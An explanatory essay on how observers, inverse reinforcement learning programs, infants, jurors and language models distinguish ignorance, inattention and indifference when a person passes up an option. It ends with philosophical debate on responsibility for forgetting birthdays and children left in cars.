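Banerjee and colleagues simulated 100 trips by a driver who tended to overlook ice and to notice cones. They gave an inverse reinforcement learning program the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, or on ice between two cones. The program could also adjust how random the driver was and how much the driver discounted later rewards. Even the best fit was poor. The original driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted driver crossed the first and largely avoided the second. The fitted driver was also more erratic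 and sometimes never reached the goal.

A simplified case with two equally short routes, each crossing an ice patch, suggests why. The risk of skidding lowers the expected reward by 5 on one route and by 20 on the other. A driver who isn't thinking about ice has no reason to prefer either route and takes each half the time. A driver who enjoys ice, and gets a bonus of $b$ for crossing it, values the routes at $b - 5$ and $b - 20$, so the first is better by 15 however large the bonus is. With $\beta = 1$, this driver would almost never take the second.

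The observer can bring the split closer to 50/50 only by making the driver more random. A 60/40 split requires lowering $\beta$ to about 0.03, but a driver that random hits a cone about 43% of the time when it could freely choose a clear square instead. So the imitation has to be too lopsided or too erratic, and Banerjee and colleagues' best fit had both problems.

This doesn't rule out a reward that fits the trips. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that an observer who can assign a separate reward to every action in every situation can fit almost any behavior. But such a reward would only record what one driver did on one road, and it wouldn't help predict what that driver does on the next. The test was also easy for the attention-aware program, which used the same model that had generated the trips.

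Programs that infer only rewards can still be useful. Rawat and Rust describe one that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its route recommendations by 16% to 24%. They believe it is the largest published real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning. Such a program would presumably infer that drivers dislike a shortcut when most of them don't know about it. This may not matter for predicting where people will drive, but it doesn't help a driver who would be glad to hear of the shortcut.

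### Scenes from real traffic

In the toy world, a computer can work out the exact best policy for every construal. Real traffic is too complicated for that. A scene with 15 other vehicles has 32,768 possible construals, and each needs its own policy.

Banerjee and colleagues used less computation by taking a neural network already trained to drive in a simulator and hiding some of the vehicles from it. They treated the network's driving as the plan of a driver who attends only to the remaining vehicles. In a highway scene, the network drove almost normally when shown only the vehicle ahead, which it had to pass, but when shown only a vehicle behind, it headed straight for its destination and crashed.

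The researchers chose ten scenes with a lot of merging, yielding and lane changing from real traffic recordings by Waymo, a self-driving car company. The simulated drivers had three biases, based on how far another vehicle lay from the driver's direction of travel, how much the two vehicles' headings differed, and whether the two were getting closer to each other. The researchers simulated 215 drivers with different weights and gave the program 80 trips by each.

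The program recovered the weights reliably from 80 nine-second trips, a total of 12 minutes of driving. When the researchers varied the amount of data from 1.5 to 75 minutes, the estimates stopped improving at about 12 minutes. Estimating one driver's weights took three and a half minutes on a laptop.

To make this possible, the researchers allowed each driver to attend to only one other vehicle. That cut the number of construals to 166 for all ten scenes. People who are merging usually need to track more than one vehicle, which the program could not represent.

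The program estimated only the network's biases, never a human driver's, although the surrounding vehicles followed paths that people had driven. The experiment also used the same assumptions to generate the data and to analyse it. This is a sensible first test, because a method that fails even when its assumptions hold is no use. It shows that a few minutes of driving contain enough information to identify a driver's habits, provided that drivers form their picture of the surroundings as the model assumes.

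There are reasons to doubt that people choose what to represent in the way value-guided construal assumes. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* compares that model with a simulated planner that adds objects as it imagines a route. The comparison uses the two maze experiments by Ho and colleagues in which people uncovered obstacles with a mouse. The just-in-time model's predictions correlated at 0.88 and 0.95 with the share of people who uncovered each obstacle, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. If a driver missed a cone only because no imagined route went near it, attention-aware inverse planning would have to attribute the omission to a bias against cones.

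The spotlight effect that da Silva Castanheira and colleagues found could mislead the program in a similar way. That would be easier to fix, because the bias is a weighted sum and a modeller could add a term for how close together the objects are.

### What each model can tell apart

Rane and colleagues' program separates preferences from construals, but its construals cover both ignorance and inattention. Alice may never have learned that the building is unlocked, or she may walk past the open door every day without thinking of it. In both cases, $\tilde{T}$ contains a solid block. In the 2023 version of the paper, Alice could cut through the buildings "if only she knew that they are unlocked". The 2024 conference version changes "knew" to "noticed" but keeps the same equations.

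The observer doesn't need to know whether Alice overlooked the door or believes it is locked to infer what she values, because she prefers the bakery either way. The difference does matter for predicting what she will do. If she overlooked the door this morning, she may notice it tomorrow, but if she believes it is locked, she will keep walking past.

Banerjee and colleagues' program makes the opposite mistake to the one the reward-only program makes about Alice. It assumes that the driver's rewards are known, so it attributes every odd choice to attention or chance. For example, a driver might see the cone in the lane but place a penalty of only 2 on hitting it. Steering around it carries a penalty of 3, so this driver hits the cone on purpose. The program assumes that the penalty for hitting a cone is 10, so it infers that the driver tends not to notice cones.

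Banerjee and colleagues leave joint inference about rewards and attention to future work. Scenes in which avoiding a cone has no downside could help, because a driver who minds cones only slightly would still avoid them there, unlike one who hasn't noticed them.

Merker and colleagues' robot estimates attention and value together from two sets of demonstrations, one given before it draws the teacher's attention to the neglected features and one given after. The program uses the same values for both sets, but it assumes that the teacher paid little attention to those features in the first set and full attention in the second. Suppose keeping away from the laptop has a weight of 4, and the teacher at first attends to it at a tenth of full strength. The early demonstrations then look as if the weight were 0.4, and the later ones show the full 4. A program that pooled the two sets would estimate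 a weight in between. But the model has no term for what the teacher believes, so it can't distinguish a teacher who forgot about the laptop from one who thought it was a tray.

In models of *rational inattention*, an agent decides how much effort to put into gathering information, then chooses the best action given what it has learned. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives the conditions under which some combination of a utility function and a cost of information explains an agent's actions, and shows how to estimate both. One application is to agents that search for something. If a person looks in one drawer for a pen and gives up, they may place little value on the pen or find searching a nuisance. The method looks for a value for the pen and a cost of searching that together fit everything the person did, but other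 pairs may fit too.

Here, not looking leads to not knowing, so ignorance and inattention are two stages of the same process. This suits the driver who doesn't check the blind spot, but it suits Alice less well, because an agent that weighs whether to look must already have the thing in mind as a possibility.

The table compares these models with Evans and colleagues' model of the donut buyer.

| Model | Ignorance | Inattention | Indifference |
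|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | inferred | no separate term | inferred |
| Rane and colleagues | inferred, but not told apart from inattention | inferred, but not told apart from ignorance | inferred |
| Banerjee and colleagues | no separate term | inferred | ruled out, because the rewards are known |
| Merker and colleagues | no separate term | inferred with the teacher's help | inferred with the teacher's help |
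| Rational inattention | a result of not looking | inferred as a cost of looking | inferred |

### Could one model include all three?

None of these models has a separate term for each explanation, and other recent work also tends to vary one part of the problem at a time. *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (2026) uses people's choices and the way their responses unfold to infer how individuals differ in the effort they put into a decision, but it keeps the task and the goal fixed. It describes earlier methods that also relax a single assumption, for example by letting rewards change over time or treating the constraints on the agent as unknown.

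*People Reconstruct Others’ Cognitive Processes by Representing Their Minds as Computational Systems* describes a model that infers whether someone was distracted or trying to remember something. According to its abstract, earlier computational models of how people understand each other dealt only with mental states such as knowledge and preferences. A program that already infers beliefs and desires could use a model of this kind to infer distraction as well.

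*AutoToM* (2025) offers a possible way to combine the parts. A modeller normally decides in advance which mental states an inverse planning model should contain. AutoToM instead proposes a set for the case at hand and adjusts it as it goes. Its examples are goals, desires and beliefs, but the set could in principle also include a construal.

Writing down a model with all three is not difficult. Let $b$ be the agent's beliefs, $C$ its construal and $R$ its rewards. Then

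$$P(R, b, C \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, b, C) \times P(C \mid R, b) \times P(b) \times P(R)$$

The agent forms beliefs, chooses which part of the situation to think about, and plans using only that part. Its choice of what to think about depends on the rewards because, in value-guided construal, people include what is useful for getting what they want. A change in the rewards therefore affects both what the agent thinks about and what it does, which makes the inference harder than adding an unknown that didn't depend on the rewards.

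Finding behaviour that distinguishes the readings is harder. If Alice is certain that the building is locked, she takes the same route as she would if she hadn't thought of it, so recording the route more precisely doesn't help. Her behaviour can differ if she is unsure, because trying the handle may be worth the effort, as looking behind the building could be for the student at the food trucks. If she walks past, she may be nearly certain that the door is locked, not be thinking about it, or like the bakery less than the observer supposed.

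## How well do people and language models tell the three apart?

Infants face a version of the observer's problem when they watch someone reach for one toy and leave another. The person may not have seen the other toy, may have forgotten it, or may not want it. Several experiments suggest that by their first birthday, and perhaps by six months, infants allow for the possibility that the person hasn't seen it.

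The experiments build on a task the psychologist Amanda Woodward introduced in 1998. An infant watches an agent repeatedly reach for object A while object B stands nearby. The experimenter then swaps the objects' positions, and the agent reaches for one of them. Infants tend to look longer at events they didn't expect, and here they look longer when the agent takes B, so they apparently expected her to keep choosing A. But if A was the only object at first and B appears only at the test, infants look equally long at both outcomes. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016), in *Psychological Reasoning in Infancy*, explain this by saying that the infants haven't seen the agent choose between the objects. She may have taken A because she liked it or because nothing else was there.

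Luo and Baillargeon (2007) used this difference to test whether 12.5-month-old infants take account of an agent's ignorance. The infants could always see both objects, but the agent could see only A, through a transparent screen, because an opaque screen hid B from her. In the ignorance condition, she had no way of knowing that B was there. In the knowledge condition, she had put B there herself before the trials began. She then reached around the transparent screen for A in every trial. Once the screens were removed for the test, infants in the knowledge condition looked longer if she took B than if she took A. Infants in the ignorance condition looked equally long whichever object she took, as if A had been the only object during the earlier trials.

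These infants didn't count the hidden toy as something the agent had rejected, much as Baker and colleagues' adult participants didn't count a food truck hidden behind a building. Luo and Johnson (2009), in *Recognizing the role of perception in action at 6 months*, found the same pattern in infants half that age, whether a large screen hid the second object or the agent sat with her back to it. Kim and Song (2015) later recorded where six-month-olds looked before the agent moved. According to Baillargeon and colleagues, the infants anticipated a reach for A only if the agent had known about both objects.

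The knowledge condition also bears on inattention, because the agent couldn't see B while she was reaching and might have forgotten about it. The infants evidently didn't allow for this, and took her reaches as a sign of preference because she had once handled B.

### What infants conclude about the toy left behind

Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, question whether infants in these experiments were thinking about preferences at all. Infants often encounter new objects, and they could predict very little if they needed fresh evidence about preferences each time. Hernik and Southgate suggest that when an agent goes straight to a lone object, infants may not see enough to identify the object as the agent's goal. The infants would then form no expectation about what the agent will do, so they would not be surprised later.

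In one experiment, 32 nine-month-olds watched an animated red block approach a single object. Half saw the block go around a wall to reach the object, and half saw it take the same path with no wall there. A new object then appeared where the old one had been, and the old one moved to the other side. Of the infants who had seen the wall, 12 out of 16 looked longer when the block went to the new object than when it went to the old one, compared with 7 out of 16 in the other group. Seeing the block take a sensible detour was enough to make infants expect it to pursue its old goal, although they had no evidence of how much it would like the new object.

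If Hernik and Southgate are right, infants in the ignorance condition may have failed to work out the agent's goal, rather than reasoning that she might have preferred B had she seen it. They must still have left B out of her options, because they could see it themselves and reacted differently from infants who thought she knew about it. The objection therefore weakens the evidence that infants reason about untested preferences more than the evidence that they keep track of what others can see.

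Baillargeon and colleagues interpret the wall experiment differently. They count going around an obstacle as evidence that the agent likes the object, so in their view the infants did have information about its preferences. But then it is puzzling that infants in the ignorance condition showed no expectation, since that agent also had to reach around a screen. Hernik and Southgate's account has the same difficulty. Perhaps the infants didn't regard a transparent screen as much of an obstacle.

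Another objection applies when the agent does know about B. Someone who keeps choosing A over B may want A or may be avoiding B, and Woodward's task can't show which explanation infants adopt. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015), in *Infants' representations of others' goals*, separated these explanations by keeping one object the same on every trial and changing the other. Some seven-month-olds saw a hand always pick up the constant object, while others saw it always pick up the new object and leave the constant one. After as many as 14 trials, the hand's choice changed.

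In the first group, 14 of 16 infants looked longer when the hand took something other than its usual object. In the second group, only 4 of 16 looked longer when the hand picked up the object it had always left. Fourteen-month-olds weren't surprised by this either. In a further experiment with no hand, seven-month-olds did look longer when an object that had always stayed still began to move, so the infants hadn't just overlooked the object the hand left.

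Infants therefore seem to infer that people want what they take, but not that they dislike what they leave. In Luo and Baillargeon's experiment, B probably mattered because its presence made the reach for A a choice, not because infants thought the agent disliked B. Infants thus avoid the mistake, which adults make, of inferring dislike from a passed-up option. But they don't avoid it by recognizing that the agent might not know about the option, since they also don't infer dislike when the agent has every chance to see it.

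Older infants can learn something about the value of an option an agent passes up. In an experiment Baillargeon and colleagues describe, 16-month-olds saw an agent choose a red football over a yellow one, and then the yellow one over a green one. The infants expected her to choose red over green, so they must have understood that leaving the yellow ball the first time didn't mean she had no use for it.

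Infants also allow for an agent who wants something but can't take it. When an agent gazes at one of two toys within her reach and doesn't pick it up, eight-month-olds normally draw no conclusion about her preferences. If her hands are busy holding a cup or she is sitting behind a small window, they conclude that she likes the toy. By 12 months, infants draw this conclusion even when nothing prevents her from taking it, perhaps because their parents have taught them that people may look at things without touching them.

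Of this work, an experiment on mental effort by Scott and Baillargeon (2013) comes closest to inattention. An agent watched someone put one toy under a transparent cover and an identical toy under an opaque one. Both were equally easy to reach, but 16-month-olds expected her to go for the toy she could still see. Scott and Baillargeon conclude that infants consider how much thought an action requires. A simpler explanation may be that infants have learned that people reach for what they can see. Under either explanation, the infants did not have to work out why someone had ignored an option that would have served her better.

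### How reliable are the infant results?

Most of these conclusions rest on looking times, which are open to other explanations. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* reports that nine-month-olds looked mainly at the object the agent approached, so the other object was still relatively new to them at the test. They might look longer at it for that reason alone. But novelty doesn't explain the result of the ignorance experiment well. Infants in the knowledge condition had already watched the agent handle B, which should have made it less novel, yet only they looked longer when she took it.

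A bigger worry is that many results on how infants understand other minds have been hard to reproduce. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) reviews the attempts to do so. One survey of 65 published and unpublished studies, mostly about false beliefs, counted more failures and partial successes than full replications. In several of the studies, participants didn't anticipate what an agent would do even when its beliefs were true.

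Supporters and critics of the early findings then collaborated on a project called ManyBabies 2. They tested 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*). The participants watched an animated chase through an opaque, Y-shaped tunnel with a box at each exit. The character being chased hid in one box and then moved to the other. Its pursuer either saw all of this or went away and came back when it was over. While the pursuer was inside the tunnel, the researchers recorded which exit the participants looked at.

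The adults looked towards the correct exit more when the pursuer knew where to go than when it didn't. The toddlers didn't show this pattern. According to Zimmer, they tended to look towards the real hiding place in both conditions, and did so more when the pursuer was ignorant.

This isn't a direct replication of Luo and Baillargeon's experiment, which tested preferences and used younger infants and a simpler scene. Toddlers who had to follow two hiding places may have lost track of who had seen what. The researchers had also said in advance that a negative result wouldn't show that toddlers can't understand ignorance, because they had designed the scene to match future false-belief tests rather than to be as easy as possible. Still, the toddlers were up to four times as old as Luo and Johnson's infants, and the sample was far larger than in the early studies. The claim that six-month-olds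 reason about ignorance now needs its own large replication.

### Adults expect too much noticing

Adults understand that someone who wasn't there may not know what happened, but they find it harder to judge what someone who was there will have noticed. Most participants in Rane and colleagues' experiment allowed for inattention after being warned that the notches were easy to miss. Without such a warning, people have to rely on their own sense of what is noticeable, which tends to mislead them.

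Levin and colleagues (2000) showed in *Change blindness blindness* that people overestimate how well they and others would notice visual changes. Earlier experiments had found that people often miss large changes in a scene. In one, a stranger asked pedestrians for directions, two people carrying a door passed between them, and a different person took the stranger's place. About half the pedestrians didn't notice. Levin and colleagues described this switch and three changes in short films to students and asked whether they would have noticed. Most said yes, even for changes that hardly any real viewers had detected. In a second experiment, half the participants predicted what somebody else would notice, and they overestimated that too.

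An observer who shares the belief that people notice nearly everything in front of them will attribute too few omissions to inattention. When someone fails to react, the observer will conclude that the person noticed and didn't care, or is lying about not having noticed.

That assumption may have contributed to a police officer's conviction. One night in 1995, Kenneth Conley of the Boston police was chasing a suspect when he ran past several other officers beating a plain-clothes colleague they had mistaken for a suspect. Conley testified that he hadn't seen the assault, although he agreed he had been close by. Prosecutors argued he must have seen it and was protecting his fellow officers. A jury convicted him of perjury and obstruction of justice, and the courts later overturned the conviction for reasons unrelated to attention.

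Chabris and colleagues (2011) re-created the situation in *You do not talk about Fight Club if you do not notice Fight Club*. Each participant jogged behind a researcher and counted how often the researcher touched his head, while three other people staged a fight beside the path. Only 35% of the runners noticed the fight at night, and 56% noticed it in daylight. In another daytime test, 72% of runners who counted nothing noticed the fight, compared with 42% of those who kept separate counts for the researcher's left and right hands.

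The experiment can't establish what Conley saw, because a trained officer might be more alert to violence than a student, or more absorbed in the chase. But it does show that his account was plausible, and a rough calculation shows how much that matters. Suppose two observers hear his denial, and both assume that an officer who saw the assault would deny seeing it half the time, while one who missed it would always say so. If the first observer thinks that 95% of people would notice the assault, they should give the denial a 10% chance of being true. If the second uses the 35% from the night-time experiment, they should give it a 79% chance.

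The runners also show that a person's task affects what they notice. An observer can better judge whether inattention is a likely explanation by finding out what else the person had to concentrate on, which is often easier to learn than what they were thinking.

### Mock jurors and guilty minds

Criminal courts regularly require ordinary people to decide whether someone knew about a danger, overlooked it or disregarded it. Many American states use categories from the Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws from 1962. The table shows roughly how these categories match the three readings when someone causes harm unintentionally.

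| Legal category | The person's state of mind | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|
| knowing | practically certain that the harm will happen | indifference |
| reckless | aware of a serious risk and disregards it | indifference |
| negligent | unaware of a serious risk, but should have been aware | inattention or avoidable ignorance |
| blameless | unaware, and had no reason to be aware | ignorance |

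*Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen and colleagues, 2011) tested whether people can tell these categories apart. Participants read short scenarios in which someone caused harm either purposely or in one of the four states of mind in the table. Even without the legal definitions, they regularly and accurately distinguished purposeful, negligent and blameless acts. But they couldn't reliably distinguish knowing acts from reckless ones, a distinction that can decide whether a homicide is murder or manslaughter.

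This result is fairly encouraging for explaining an ignored danger. The knowing and the reckless person both had the danger in mind and went ahead, so an observer who confuses them misjudges how likely the person thought the harm was, but still recognizes that the person disregarded the danger rather than overlooked it.

However, participants knew from the scenarios what the person was aware of, whereas real jurors have to infer it from what the person did and said. The study shows that people recognise the difference between overlooking and disregarding once they know the facts, but not that they can work out which one happened. In Conley's trial, the jury struggled to decide whether he had seen the assault.

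In *Decoding Guilty Minds*, Ginther and colleagues (2018) came closer to the juror's real task by asking people eligible for jury service to infer what someone had known about a relevant fact, such as whether a briefcase contained drugs. Across six studies, participants with little or no training applied the legal categories largely as the code's drafters had assumed they would. There was no independent record of what a real carrier had been thinking, so the results show agreement with the legal scheme but can't show whether the participants' inferences were correct.

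The legal categories also leave one distinction out. A nurse who never learned that two drugs interact and a nurse who knew it but didn't think of it during a busy shift may both be negligent. A juror could put both in the correct category without deciding whether the mistake was due to ignorance or inattention. (How much people blame someone for negligence is a separate matter.)

### Language models and ignorance

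Researchers now give many of the tests that psychologists devised for people to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, but they disagree about how to interpret the scores. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) traces much of the disagreement to two meanings of "theory of mind", the usual term for the ability to reason about mental states. Some researchers use the term to mean giving the same answers as people, and others use it to mean arriving at those answers in the same way.

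They compare this to the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror. Touching the dot is supposed to show that it recognises itself. But an engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, and the robot would pass without recognising itself.

A similar shortcut can produce the wrong explanation of an omission. Gurney and Marsella's bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" comes from a standard story for testing whether someone can recognise a false belief. In 2023, Ullman found that small changes to such stories caused a language model to answer incorrectly. When the bag was transparent, so the person in the story could see the popcorn, the model still answered that she believed the label. It treated her as ignorant of what she could see, presumably because the story resembled one in which the person doesn't know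 what is in the bag.

Models have improved a great deal since then, though unevenly. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions covering 46 kinds of task. The best models of late 2025 answered over 80% correctly, compared with around half for models from 2023. Most scores on questions about desires were between 80% and 95%. On questions about what somebody else can perceive, the median was only about 20%. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%, so the models evidently tended to choose a particular wrong answer.

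That imbalance could matter for explaining ignored options, because an observer that readily infers what people want but misjudges what they can see would tend to attribute omissions to desires when the cause was a blocked view. Tong and colleagues didn't test this directly. They also required models to answer without working through the problem first, and some of the perception questions involved reconstructing a scene from another person's position. The low scores may therefore reflect trouble with spatial reasoning as much as trouble understanding other minds.

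### From a belief to what the person will do

To explain an omission, an observer has to work out both what the person believes and what someone with that belief would do. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested these abilities separately in six language models.

In one set of tasks, five people try to schedule meetings around their existing appointments, some of which they can move for a penalty. Everyone starts with the same information, but some people later learn that an appointment they thought was movable is fixed. The model reads the whole story, including this change. It then has to say what each person believes and, separately, produce the schedule with the lowest total penalty from one person's point of view. If that person didn't learn about the change, the right answer may be a schedule that moves the fixed appointment, because they still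 think it can be moved.

The researchers also tested beliefs about where household objects were, after people had moved around, searched rooms and sent each other messages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models when they were given only the story.

| Model | Beliefs about objects | Beliefs about calendars | Schedules that fit the person's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
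| Qwen3.5-4B | 49 | 3 | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63 | 96 | 89 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71 | 100 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99 | 97 | 100 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95 | 93 | 81 |

Claude Opus 5.5 identified every calendar belief correctly but often produced the wrong schedule. When the researchers supplied the correct beliefs, its score rose only to between 77% and 81%, which suggests that most of the errors came from the difficulty of scheduling rather than from a failure to apply the beliefs. Finding the best arrangement of five meetings is hard in itself, and a schedule counts as wrong if a slightly better one exists.

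The household results give more reason for concern about ignorance. Claude got a person's belief wrong 36% of the time when the person had learned nothing new and the belief should have stayed the same, but only 8% of the time when the person had received new information. An observer that wrongly assumes beliefs have changed may credit people with facts they never learned, and then mistake their ignorance for indifference. Not all language models share this weakness, since GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong only 4% of the time in the first case and 16% in the second.

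A correct prediction is also weak evidence that a model has inferred all of a person's beliefs correctly, because the prediction depends on only one of them. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, correctly predicted where a person would look for an object in 145 cases, but in all of them it was wrong about some of the person's other beliefs. In 26 cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got all the beliefs right but the prediction wrong.

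Models have more trouble when they take part in the situation themselves. In *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), models control characters in a simulated house. Each character has private information and can send only a few messages. For example, one character might put a bowl on a table in a room that a second character can't enter, and the second has to know it is there. On the harder half of the 300 tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, although they correctly answered 45% of direct questions about what the other characters knew. The researchers traced 93% of the failures they examined to problems such as not passing on information that a partner lacked.

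The zero is less striking than it sounds because the researchers generated the harder tasks largely from examples that current models had failed, including GPT-5.4, one of the seven they tested. On the standard tasks, models were sometimes better at acting than at answering. The model listed as Gemini-Pro completed 39% of those tasks on average but correctly answered only 28% of the questions about beliefs. The experiment shows that models often fail to give the "inform" response from the canteen example, which is to tell a partner something useful. It is less clear that they generally know what the partner is missing when this happens.

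### Do any of the tests cover inattention?

In both the scheduling and the household tests, people are ignorant because they were somewhere else or nobody told them. Under Yin and colleagues' scoring rules, a person who receives a message takes it in and remembers it until something contradicts it. Juneja and colleagues likewise count a character as knowing whatever it has seen or heard. Neither test includes a person who reads that an appointment is fixed and then forgets it while planning the week, and a model that predicted such a lapse would lose marks.

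Tong and colleagues cover a wider range of mental states, sorting their questions into categories such as perception, knowledge, belief and desire. They have no category for attention, although a question about overlooking something could fall under one of these.

These tests also make ignorance easier to recognise than usual. Yin and colleagues tell the model which appointments people would rather not move, and Juneja and colleagues give the characters their goals, so the model doesn't have to decide whether a person who ignored an option was unaware of it or had no use for it. A high score therefore shows that a model can follow the consequences of ignorance when it already knows what the person wants. The model is in a similar position to someone who observes Baker and colleagues' student after being told that he loves Mexican food.

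A test of inattention would be harder to mark. A story can state whether somebody received a message, but whether a busy person will think of it at the right moment is a matter of probability. The runners in Chabris and colleagues' study noticed the same kind of fight between 35% and 72% of the time, depending on the light and on what they had to count. A fair test would need rates like these from real people in many situations. It couldn't rely on the question writers' sense of what is obvious, since Levin and colleagues found that such intuitions are too optimistic about what people notice. Language models learn from human writing and ratings, so they may have picked up the same optimism, but none of these tests would reveal it.

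## Does failing to notice something show that a person cares less about it?

A man forgets a close friend's birthday, although he knows the date. Under the models described above, this would count as inattention and would not change what an observer infers about his values. His friend may still wonder whether he cares less, because people tend to remember what matters to them.

The friend has a point. Greater care and attention lead to better memory, other things being equal, and the University of Aberdeen's *The Psychology of Being Forgotten*, a research proposal, argues on these grounds that people can reasonably take being forgotten as a sign that they are unimportant. Value-guided construal leads to a similar conclusion. If people think of a thing only when doing so is worth the effort, then, roughly, they think of it when

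$$p \times v > \text{effort}$$

where $p$ is the chance that thinking of it will change what happens, and $v$ is how much that change matters to them. Suppose keeping the birthday in mind takes effort worth 1, and the man has a 10% chance of missing it if he doesn't bother. By the rule, he keeps it in mind if remembering is worth more than 10 to him, so an observer who sees him forget can infer that it is worth less.

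But if his phone has reminded him of every birthday for years, the chance of missing this one may be only 1%. The limit is then 100, and forgetting a birthday because the phone broke is much weaker evidence of how much he cares. Moving house that week would also raise the limit, because it would make it harder to remember anything else.

Low concern of this kind differs from indifference, because the man never weighed the birthday. But it makes both inattention and indifference more likely, so an observer can't treat the two as unrelated. The canteen example assumed that the inattentive worker liked curry. But people who like curry are probably more likely to think of it, so they will be less common among workers who don't think of it than in the workforce as a whole.

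Failing to notice something is evidence that a person cares less about it only to the extent that people tend to notice what they care about. But people also ignore things out of habit, as they did with the notched blocks, and philosophers disagree about how closely forgetting reflects what a person values.

### What a forgotten birthday expresses

Angela Smith's *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005) begins with Smith forgetting a close friend's birthday. She hadn't chosen to forget, but she felt at fault and apologised. She explains her reaction by arguing that anyone who judges a friend to be important should tend to notice and remember things that concern the friend, so forgetting is some indication that the person doesn't really hold that judgment. Her *Control, responsibility, and moral assessment* (2006) describes other philosophers who question the common view that people are responsible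 only for what they choose or voluntarily control.

Chandra Sripada also connects responsibility with what a person cares about, but reaches the opposite verdict about a forgotten birthday. Murray, Murray and colleagues quote his example in *Responsibility for Forgetting*. A grandmother who has called her grandson on his birthday in past years is playing cards when somebody mentions the date. It doesn't remind her of his birthday, so she doesn't call. Sripada concludes that the lapse doesn't express who she is and that she isn't responsible for it. Her calls in past years make this convincing because they are evidence that she cares about his birthday.

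Santiago Amaya's *Agency and Mistakes* explains how people can forget to do something they fully intend to do. For example, someone decides in the morning to have a milkshake at lunch. At noon, still thinking about a paper they are writing, they walk out of habit to their usual salad bar instead of the burger place, and realise only after the meal that they forgot the milkshake. Neither the intention nor the habit was at fault, but the intention didn't come to mind at the right moment. Amaya calls this a *slip* and counts it as a performance mistake, which is a failure to act on one's attitudes rather than a fault in the attitudes themselves.

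Freud explained slips by hidden motives, and a follower might say that this person secretly wanted salad. Amaya replies that such motives often show up nowhere else in the person's life, whereas the habit already existed and explains why they ended up at that particular place. An observer can check in the same way whether low concern explains a lapse. If a man forgot a birthday because he doesn't care about his friend, there should be other signs that he doesn't care.

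Amaya's diner had formed an intention, but an observer often can't tell whether someone has. A man who buys a birthday card and forgets to post it has made a slip. Caring friends tend to plan for birthdays, so the unposted card is good evidence that he cared. If the birthday never crosses his mind in the weeks beforehand, he has no intention to carry out, and his failure to plan fits Smith's explanation better.

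George Sher's *Who Knew?* (2009) argues against the "searchlight view", on which people are responsible only for what they are aware of when they act. A review on the legal website Jotwell retells two of his cases. Alessandra leaves her dog in the car on a hot day while she picks up her children from school, runs into problems with them, and forgets the dog for hours. Scout gives a colicky baby fruit juice and vodka, not knowing that alcohol is bad for babies. Sher argues that people blame both Alessandra, who was inattentive, and Scout, who was ignorant. On his account, people are responsible for failing to realise something if the failure falls below the standard that applies to them and results from the attitudes, dispositions and traits that make them who they are.

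People can fail to notice something they care about. Alessandra may forget the dog because she is so worried about her children. Her lapse would then show where her attention was, but not that she cares little for the dog. Sher could also hold the man responsible for missing the birthday through disorganisation, whatever he feels about his friend.

### A parent who forgets a child

Every year, dozens of children in the United States die of heatstroke in cars. In a law article on these deaths, Breitfeld distinguishes three groups of parents: those who truly forgot the child, those who took a risk because they didn't understand the danger, and those who were criminally negligent or killed on purpose. The first group was inattentive and the second was ignorant. Any indifferent parents would belong in the third.

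Murray and colleagues describe a father in Texas who forgot to drop his daughter off at daycare before work. Her mother normally took her but had an early meeting that day. The rule that attention follows value can't explain a case like this. If a child's life is worth a million times the effort of thinking about her, a parent should keep her in mind whenever the chance of forgetting her is above one in a million. An observer who trusted the rule would have to conclude that the father hardly valued his daughter.

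Failing to notice something is probably not a reliable sign that a person cares less about it. In Monash Lens' *How the neuroscience of memory failure may prevent fatal distraction* (2018), the researcher Mundy explains that working memory can hold only so many things at once, and that when one drops out, the brain isn't assessing its importance.

Amaya's approach also explains why the father forgot on that particular day. Murray and colleagues note that caregivers who forget a child have usually departed from their routine and are rushing to work. Low concern wouldn't explain why the lapses cluster on such days. The behavioural neuroscientist David Diamond, who has interviewed parents and testified as an expert witness, also treats the driver's loss of awareness of the child as central to his explanation. Interviews after a death are imperfect evidence of what a parent was thinking, but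 an investigator can check whether the parent's routine had changed.

Smith can reply that caring tends to affect what people remember, though stress or a broken routine can interfere. This is sensible, but an observer then has to check for interference before concluding anything about values. Sher can hold the father responsible if the lapse resulted from a lasting trait, such as a tendency to get absorbed in work, without supposing that he loved his daughter less.

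A forgotten birthday remains harder to interpret than a forgotten child. Almost all parents care whether their child lives, but many people don't care much about birthdays, so even before we know the details, low concern is a more likely explanation for forgetting a birthday.

### What people conclude when someone forgets

Ray, Gomillion and colleagues, in *On Being Forgotten*, studied forgetting as a signal of how much people matter to each other. According to the University of Aberdeen's *Forget about it*, a summary of their research, people felt less close to someone who had forgotten them because they inferred that they mattered less to that person. Excuses such as "she was distracted" reduced this effect but didn't remove it.

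People who kept diaries for the research reported about seven incidents of forgetting in two weeks, according to The Conversation's *How often do people forget things about one another?*. At that rate, most incidents can't mean much. Friends forgot things roughly as often as acquaintances did, but friends also know more about each other and so have more to forget. The similar rates therefore don't show that closeness makes no difference to memory. Complete failures to recognise someone made up only 9% of the incidents and came mainly from new or casual contacts.

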